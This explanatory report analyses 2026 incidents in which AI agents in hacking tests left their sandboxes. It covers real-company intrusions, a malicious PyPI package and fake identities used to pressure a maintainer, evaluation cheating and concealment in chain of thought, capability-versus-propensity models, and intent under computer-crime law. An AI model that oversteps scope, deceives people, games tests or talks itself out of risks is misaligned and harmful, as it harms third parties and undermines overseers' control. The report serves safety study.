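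All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments from Irregular, the company behind the MegaCorp experiments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but did not tell them which systems were in scope or where they could look for the flag. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests, though they still had their ordinary safety training.

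In August, Anthropic found another incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, covers all four incidents, which took place in seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. It goes into much more depth on the three that Anthropic had disclosed in July.

### What the four models did

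Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application, which was set up as a practice target. It attacked the target for about 1,800 actions without success, then looked for anything else that belonged to the company. A real company had a nearly identical name, and its live application was open to the internet. In the most aggressive of four runs, the model downloaded the email addresses and chat histories of the real company's users and deleted an account. It stopped when the application no longer responded.

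An internal research model, about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, lost its target partway through the task because the test environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model came across the open internet. It reasoned for about 50,000 tokens about whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets, assumed the machines near its own target belonged to other competitors, and broke into one. When it later recognised the name of a real company, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

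Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company's network. A document there included instructions for employees to install a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To publish a malicious package under that name, the model spent most of the run trying to register an account, at one point searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the package. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the scanners leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the live database of the company that ran the scanner.

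Early in this run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the concern, partly because the machines showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it another machine's network address. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented the command for doing so from working. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run. In the choice model, this agent had tried to take the value h for stopping. It also found a way onto the internet and entered a third party's machine, where it used a password from a file to gain administrator rights and then read one person's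 private information.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" for several reasons. The models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw to get out. Anthropic had asked the models to attack a target and had wrongly told them that they could not reach the internet. Practice networks often include realistic details, so a realistic target alone did not indicate a mistake. The newest of the three models had also stopped without prompting once it recognised a real company.

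The same July post contained evidence against this view. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In the September assessment, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. It now calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, which correspond roughly to an r too low for the evidence and a c that is too small.

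Much of the new evidence comes from resampling. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, often after editing what it had just seen, and counted what it did next.

The results suggest that Opus 4.7 was mistaken about having permission. When the researchers interrupted the run to ask whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time. It also claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time, and its favoured explanation was that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Adding a registration record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference, with the model still acting against the site in about two-thirds of restarts. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the site, without scanning it or changing anything. An explicit prohibition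 in the user's message reduced the rate to zero.

Opus 4.7 gave weight to permission, but it assumed that it had permission and hardly ever checked. It questioned who owned the site or whether it had authority to act in only 1.5% of restarts. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A human tester who forgot to ask who had authorised the work would be careless, even if the mistake was sincere.

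The Mythos 5 results are harder to explain as a mistake. In one experiment, just before the model committed to publishing the package, the researchers added signs that the network was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of restarts, up from about 11%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of restarts with or without these signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of cases.

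This suggests that the model avoided harm when it was certain that a target was real, but not when this was only likely. However, another result makes it less clear that the model knowingly accepted a risk to others. When asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it agreed in 17% of restarts with the added evidence and 10% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model may have written that the network looked real without concluding that anyone could be hurt.

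The model also tended to lower its stated estimates when someone challenged them. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to claiming that the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or scaled back. In one exchange, it put the chance that a target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when the researcher pointed out the inconsistency. A large c gives little protection if the agent lowers r to suit a decision it has already made.

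Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the original was busy with its task, while the copies had an explicit question to answer and did not see the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false statement about the internet. It was reasonable for the original to give that statement some weight, but less reasonable to keep doing so for many hours as contrary evidence accumulated.

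Long runs seem to have made this behavior worse. When the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of restarts if the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

The researchers also tried to read the models' internal states with tools that translate patterns of activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, one tool produced text indicating that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's explanations can be made up.

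The internal model's decision to stop had been one of the more encouraging findings in July, but the model rarely repeated it. When the researchers restarted the model at that point and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of restarts. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

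Giving the model a way out made a much bigger difference. In another experiment, the researchers told the internal model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It quit within four turns every time when restarted at the point where it had lost its target, and within ten turns in 40% of cases when restarted while it was deliberating about the internet. The choice model predicts the direction of this result, and GPT-5 and o3 responded similarly to a way out in ImpossibleBench.

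Some commentators place most of the responsibility on the test set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that the same partner built all four environments, and treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than as four independent model failures. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed.

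The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising one, or why Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence suggested that it had reached one too. Anthropic thinks a decision it made in training probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual behaviour. It had built impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and it trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It chose the version without them, largely because employees found it more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake.

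None of this shows a hostile goal. According to Anthropic, every model kept working on its exercise, none tried to hide evidence, and none worked with other agents. But Anthropic was judging its own models, and relied on other language models to classify most of their answers. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, but it concerns how far AI speeds up the company's research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

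### A test with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, had a related incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

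AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on practice networks, where the agents had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them or their AI coding assistants to run its code. The maintainer rejected the proposal, and AISI found no evidence of real-world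 harm.

AISI discovered the activity only when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

It gives several reasons for the agents' behaviour. The task was hard, and an error in some of the prompts led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. Agents in those runs had an open connection and no explicit rule against using it. AISI had not told the agents to leave outside people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

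The faulty prompts cannot fully explain the agents' conduct, because AISI saw similar conduct in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Measuring how much the faulty prompts mattered would require comparing how often agents misbehaved with faulty prompts and with correct ones.

It is also unclear how far a mistaken belief explains the agent's conduct. AISI cannot say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. An agent that believed the maintainer was a character in an exercise could have done the same things. But this agent had real permission to use the internet, so it did not have to explain away its connection as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's test. The agent edited its posts after a challenge, which suggests that it understood how the proposal looked to others, though it could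 have seen the disguise as a move in an imagined game.

Anthropic reviewed these runs in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs (3%). Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, writes that Anthropic considered its model's behaviour severe, and describes it as serious overreach and dishonesty.

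If the two models were equally likely to misbehave and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs only about 1.7% of the time. But the runs were not independent, so the evidence for a difference between the models is weaker than this figure suggests. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A single early run may therefore have led to several of the others.

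### Meta's test and METR's catalogue

Meta disclosed a case that resembles Anthropic's. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Given the error, the model may plausibly have mistaken the other company's system for part of the test. Confirming this would require knowing what Meta had told the model about its environment and what the model wrote when it reached the other company.

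Experts disagree about what these cases have in common. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that they are examples of an old problem, in which systems find shortcuts. She said people had built these agents to find exploits and then placed them in flawed environments: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, put more weight on the agents' choices. He said the agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised, and that the models came from several developers with strong financial reasons to prevent this.

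Mitchell's explanation works best for the first steps of each incident, when an agent told to attack something looked for a target. It works less well for the fake identities in AISI's test, since AISI had asked for a practice challenge to be solved, not for a stranger to be deceived. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out that the tests had failed in different ways. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs by accident, and AISI had connected its agents deliberately. In his view, the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

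Agents had behaved similarly before the summer, and outside hacking tests. In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information for the report. According to The Decoder, it lists 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes, privilege escalation, made-up results and attempts to cover tracks. An agent that covers its tracks presumably suspects that others would object, so a mistaken belief about permission is unlikely to explain all the incidents.

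### Why the rates cannot be compared

The rate of bad runs varies widely between reviews. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's July figures come to about one run in 23,500. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million records and found seven runs to report, or about one per 69 million records. This rate is about 3,000 times lower than the July rate, although the number of known cases had gone up.

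The larger search covered reinforcement learning, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of subordinate agents, most of which gave the model little occasion to attack an outside company. Even the 141,006 runs in the July review were only those in which a model could have obtained internet access. An estimate of how often agents attack someone when they are blocked and have an open connection should count only the runs in which both conditions held.

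The reviewers also counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained access to someone else's systems. AISI also counted attempts, including a code proposal that the maintainer rejected. The technical report quoted by Willison (2026) shows that AISI's 122 runs covered two different challenges. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations, which is a count of possible victims rather than runs. METR counted 44 incidents, but calculating a rate would require the number of tasks the agents attempted.

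Anthropic and AISI also searched for incidents differently. Anthropic's first search missed an entire set of records. Its larger search used an automatic filter that sent 9.2 million records to Claude for review. AISI had few enough runs to combine automated scans with expert reading.

Even for a single model, the rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic has since built several simulations of these situations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the results of one with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which an agent could solve only by leaving a deliberately weakened sandbox. Another, called Siren, set routine tasks and placed useful resources outside the permitted environment, as Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), a Brazilian news report, explains. The results for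 Mythos 5 range from about a fifth to four-fifths:

| Test of Mythos 5 | What counted | Share of runs or scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's challenges, with real internet access | An unsanctioned action on the live internet | 21% |
| Siren, with routine tasks | Misuse of a resource outside the permitted environment | 25.8% |
| Weakened sandbox, mostly with no solution inside it | Use of credentials or files from outside the sandbox | 39% |
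| Simulated coding and data work that is impossible within the sandbox | An attempt to cross the sandbox boundary | about 60% |
| Simulated capture-the-flag task with no solution in scope | At least one severely harmful action | 82% |

In the simulated capture-the-flag test, another AI system played the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rate. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 also wrote that at least part of what it faced was fake, which was correct in this test. According to Exame's report, the Siren rates do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in everyday use. The same caution applies to the other tests.

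### Classifying the cases

Under NIST's criterion, most of these cases would probably count as cheating regardless of what the models understood, but that label would not distinguish an agent that misjudged what it was allowed to do from one that ignored those limits.

The table therefore uses a narrower test. A case counts as reward hacking if the agent tried to pass by a method that it had good reason to think was outside the task. It counts as mistaken scope if a false belief about permission explains most of what the agent did, and as mixed if there is substantial evidence of both. None of the cases is clearly reward hacking alone, unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, where most of the agents set out to deceive the scorer.

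| Case | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with the same name as its target | Mistaken scope | It knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission, and clear prohibitions stopped it. It was careless in not checking. |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Mixed | It wrote that the internet was simulated, but strong signs to the contrary did not change its actions. The trick itself may have been an intended solution within the fictional network. |
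| Internal research model attacks its target's neighbours | Mixed | It took real machines for practice targets, but only after its own target had gone and with a biased reading of the evidence. It usually quit when it had a way to do so. |
| Early Opus 4.6 enters a third party's machine | Mistaken scope, provisionally | It treated the machine as part of the exercise and had tried to abandon the task. Anthropic has examined this case less closely than the others. |
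| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Mixed | It deceived real people to solve a practice challenge, sometimes when an intended solution was available. Some prompts wrongly implied that there was none, and its beliefs about what was real are uncertain. |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test | Undetermined | Two actions in a single run are too little to separate a mistake from a shortcut. |
| Meta's model exploits a flaw at another company | Undetermined | The accidental connection is consistent with a mistake, but the outcome alone does not reveal what the model believed about its target. |

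## How the risk changes as models become more capable

The models in the 2026 incidents were among the most capable of their time, which suggests that boundary crossing may increase with capability. Whether it does depends on three rates, which can move in different directions.

### Finding, taking and succeeding

If a run offers at most one unauthorised route, the chance of a successful boundary crossing is

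F × T × S.

F is the chance that the agent finds the route, T is the chance that it takes a route it has found, and S is the chance that the attempt works. T is the closest to propensity, while F and S mostly reflect ability.

The table compares two imaginary models:

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Finds an unauthorised route (F) | 5% of runs | 50% of runs |
| Takes a route it has found (T) | 40% | 10% |
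| Attempts a crossing (F × T) | 2% of runs | 5% of runs |
| Attempt works (S) | 20% | 60% |
| Crosses successfully (F × T × S) | 0.4% of runs | 3% of runs |

The later model behaves better at each opportunity, but it attempts 2.5 times as many crossings as the earlier one and succeeds in 7.5 times as many. Its T would have to fall to 4% to keep attempts at 2% of runs, and to about 1.3% to keep successful crossings at 0.4%.

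The three factors also affect each other. In the choice model, an unauthorised route is worth more when it is more likely to work, so a skilled agent has more reason to take it. A long run can also offer several routes. If the later model has an independent 10% chance of taking each one, it will take at least one of five about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), roughly as often as the earlier model takes a single route.

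### Why the factors change

More capable agents find more ways to break into systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on the same hacking challenges. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software. The tests were authorised, but an agent that can find such flaws in its target can also find them in its sandbox.

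More capable agents can also work for longer, which gives them more time to come across a route. They also make better use of what they find. For example, a password in a settings file is useful only to an agent that can work out which service it opens.

Small improvements in skill can have a large effect on S, because an intrusion usually takes many steps. If an attack has ten steps and the agent completes each one 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative.

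Greater capability can also reduce boundary crossing. An agent that solves more tasks as intended needs another route less often, and the agents on the message board in July mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved. A more capable model may also finish sooner and be better at recognising what the instructions permit.

Solving more tasks helps only while the tasks stay the same. Irregular found that Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and evaluators tend to replace a test once models can pass it. A company that buys a better model will probably give it harder work. As models improve, agents may therefore still get stuck on about the same share of tasks.

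### An early result on abrupt changes

Several years before these incidents, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied how reward hacking changes with capability (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022). They trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. They tested nine proxy rewards across these environments and measured the true reward separately. They mainly measured capability by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

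In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal included short average journey times, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then moved faster, which raised the proxy reward, but the average journey time also rose because the agent's car was stuck.

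As capability increased, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly. Pan and colleagues warned that developers who extrapolate from smaller models would miss these abrupt falls. They found no fall for the remaining four proxies. In one version of the video game, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward, although some agents exploited a bug in the simulator.

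These agents had no concept of permission. They presumably used any behaviour they found that raised the proxy, so the abrupt changes probably came from F and S. Language models are trained in ways that can make them decline a route, but the 2022 experiments included nothing equivalent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that ability can change suddenly than that newer language models will break more rules.

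### The ability to break in

The clearest recent example of a sudden change comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with a US security firm. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Unlike earlier practice networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. The agents had to gain administrator control of the research division's systems with no instructions on how to do it.

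GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. OpenAI had released it about two weeks earlier, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

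Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The agents formed and tested hypotheses, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier practice networks.

The test was easier than a real intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and an important protection for stored passwords, and no human defenders were watching. A configuration error also let the agents reach internal services that AISI had meant to block at the start. These conditions seem to have been the same for all three models, so they make the absolute success rates hard to interpret but do less to explain the gap between Sol and the two newer models.

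Since the agents had permission to attack everything they attacked, the test says a lot about F and S but almost nothing about T.

### When cheating distorts the measurement of ability

Cheating can also distort the capability measurements needed to compare misconduct with capability. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

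METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
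| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates a model that could have completed the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes more evidence from some tasks than from others, and here it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

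The estimates differ so much because a time horizon can be very sensitive to the success rate. Suppose a model's success rate falls by five percentage points each time the tasks double in length. If counting cheats as successes adds 20 points at every length, the time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time) doubles four times, making it 16 times as long.

The choice of method also affects how Sol ranks against other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but 270 hours would put it far ahead. METR did not consider any of the three values robust. Instead, it used other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models.

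If cheats count as successes, models that cheat more will look more capable, and a plot of cheating against capability will tend to show cheating rising with capability even if the two are unrelated. Counting cheats as failures biases the plot in the opposite direction. NIST points out that loopholes that allow cheating also make comparisons unfair, because they disadvantage models that follow the intent of the instructions.

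### Five models with no clear trend

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, bears more directly on propensity. It compares how often models tried to cheat in AISI's hacking tests, by going outside the scope or breaking an explicit rule. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target, including the machine the agent was running on. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, an agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure.

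All five models cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and suggests that the details of each model's training matter a great deal.

The models took the same kind of test but differed in both capability and training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also measures attempts, or F × T, so a more capable model might have found more routes but taken a smaller share of them, leaving the rate unchanged. AISI used an automated monitor to find the attempts and warns that it may have missed some. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which could have hidden further cases.

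According to NIST's summary of ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more. One possible reason is that every task in the benchmark is impossible, so even a capable model has no honest way to solve it.

### Two opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

AISI's next comparison did find an increase. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) simulated hacking tests in which earlier attempts had failed and the agent appeared to have internet access by accident. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim uses. Here, the agent could try to plant malicious code in an open-source project outside the scope of the test. Other language models simulated the results of all the agent's actions, so no real project was at risk.

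The test used 100 scenarios, with five runs of each. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of its runs, Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. An attack counted as complete if the agent reached the stage of delivering malicious code, though the simulated maintainer rejected the code in some of these runs.

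The mix of scenarios doesn't explain the gap between Astra and Sol, although it could make the comparison unfair. AISI had identified ten of the scenarios in advance as the most likely to trigger this behaviour in Astra, and Astra attacked in 26 of its 50 runs on them. Even if the 29.2% includes those runs, Astra's rate on the other 90 scenarios would be about 27% (146 attacks minus 26, over 500 runs minus 50). Sol's rate on those 90 could not have been higher than about 7%.

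The gap is harder to interpret. Astra and Sol differed in both capability and training, although the test conditions were largely the same (GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios). Many runs ended while the agent was still trying to create a false identity, so the 29.2% reflects ability as well as willingness to attack. A more skilled model could have scored higher without being any more willing.

The models may also have differed in how readily they noticed that the environment was simulated. Souly and colleagues think this awareness may have driven some of Astra's behaviour. An agent that believes its environment is simulated has less reason to hold back, and a more capable agent may spot more mistakes in a simulation.

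On the ten selected scenarios, Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs, whereas its predecessors, Sol and GPT-5.5, never asked. The only reply it received was an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, though in ordinary use a person might have refused. Astra treated the message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that it was probably automated.

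The original instructions listed the networks that were in scope but did not explicitly exclude everything else. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks on the selected scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, a reduction of about 84%.

OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security vendor's commentary, notes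 that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

Training could explain part of OpenAI's result. OpenAI says it trained Astra after the July intrusion to respect safety restrictions more reliably. If that training included situations similar to the new test, a score of 0% would be weak evidence of how Astra behaves in unfamiliar ones. In an update to the system card, OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

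Astra may have become better at staying within boundaries it recognises, while still looking for permission where they are unclear. That would fit both OpenAI's result and the sharp fall in AISI's test after the added sentence. But Astra sometimes attacked even after classifying a target as out of scope, so unclear instructions cannot fully explain the attacks.

A lower rate of detected misconduct is also harder to interpret in a more capable model. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. METR had been somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, but warned that a successor with fewer visible faults might simply have learned to avoid detection.

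### Newer models

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The Italian news report *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* (Punto Informatico) instead links the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for future models.

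The decision shows that a newer model can have this problem even after its developer has trained against it. It doesn't show that GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6, because neither report gives both models' rates on the same test. The models' training may also have differed, and OpenAI may have become stricter about what it would release.

GPT-6.2 Astra was released to the public, but its results on Zero Energy don't show whether it stays within scope better than the model OpenAI held back. Help Net Security's article on Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model is better at finding bugs and shows less sandbox-breaking behaviour, so a more capable model does not necessarily cross more boundaries.

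On this evidence, models have become much better at finding and using unauthorised routes, but there is no single trend in how often they use them. Astra looks worse than Sol in one test and better in another. Even the three Claude models that Anthropic studied most closely reacted differently from one another to signs that their targets were real.

A better comparison would give successive models the same tasks and record separately whether each agent found a route, took it and succeeded. Souly and colleagues come closest, because they count how many runs reached each stage of an attack, from researching a maintainer to delivering the code. They could estimate T directly by also counting the runs in which an agent noticed a possible attack and decided against it.

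## Whether the agents had adversarial intent

The working definition of adversarial intent is an aim to harm, rob or defeat a system's owner. It clearly includes sabotage and excludes honest mistakes. The July intrusion is harder to classify, because many agents knew they were breaking into someone else's servers but did so to pass a test.

Three questions make such cases easier to judge. Did the agent choose the action as a means to something? Did it know the action was not permitted? Did it aim at harm, either for its own sake or to get something else?

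The answers can differ. A locksmith who opens the wrong house by mistake means to open the door but believes he has permission. A walker who takes a shortcut across a farmer's field knows he doesn't have permission, but doesn't want to damage the crops. An extortionist who smashes a shop window wants the damage, though his goal is money.

### Means, side effects and ends

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman separates intended means from foreseen side effects with the example of two bomber pilots who want to win a war. The first plans to demoralize the enemy by killing the children in a school. The second plans to destroy the munitions factory next door, and knows that the explosion will kill the same children. Both expect the deaths, but only the first pilot intends them. If they learned that the school was about to evacuate, the first pilot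 would have to change his plan, but the second could carry on. People can still blame the second pilot for the deaths, because he foresaw and accepted them.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that applies to AI agents. Take an agent that follows policy π, and some outcome X of that policy. Now imagine that X will happen anyway, whatever the agent does. If some other policy π′ would then serve the agent's goals at least as well, X was one of the agent's reasons for choosing π, so the agent intended it. In a simplified form, with U for how well a policy serves the goals, the agent intended X if

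U(π) ≤ U(π′, with X fixed as it is under π).

The full definition also covers sets of outcomes and specifies which alternative policies count.

Suppose an agent thinks that breaking into a server will give it information about the scorer, and that this information is worth a 0.30 chance of passing. The effort of breaking in subtracts 0.01, so the break-in is worth 0.29, while staying out is worth nothing. If the agent were going to get the information anyway, staying out would be worth 0.30, and it would stay out. The agent therefore intended to get the information. Suppose the break-in also slows down the owner's service. If the service were going to slow down anyway, staying out would still be worth nothing and the agent would still break in, so the slowdown is a side effect.

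The agents intended to gain access to the server as a means of reading the information, since an agent that already had access could read it without breaking in. But their plan did not depend on whether the owner had agreed. Some of the agents had asked dataset owners for access before the attack, which suggests that they wanted the data and would have taken it with or without permission.

Saying that the intrusion was only a means to an end is a weak defence on its own, since most criminal hackers also want something else, usually money. A ransomware gang intends harm as a means, because it needs a company to lose access to its files before the company will pay to get them back. The agents at Hugging Face needed the company's data but didn't need the company to lose anything.

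### What computer-crime law requires

US and UK law focus mainly on the first two questions. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), makes it a crime under subsection (a)(2) to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the intruder wanted to hurt anyone. Separate offences require intent to defraud (subsection (a)(4)) or intent to cause damage (subsection (a)(5)(A)).

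Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer. Section 2 adds a heavier offence for doing this in order to commit a further serious crime. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by a person who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about whether the acts will impair it.

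If a human had written what some of the July agents wrote, a prosecutor would have much of the evidence needed. Claude Opus 4.7, however, apparently believed that the company it attacked had agreed to take part. A human tester who sincerely believed this would lack the knowledge that section 1 requires.

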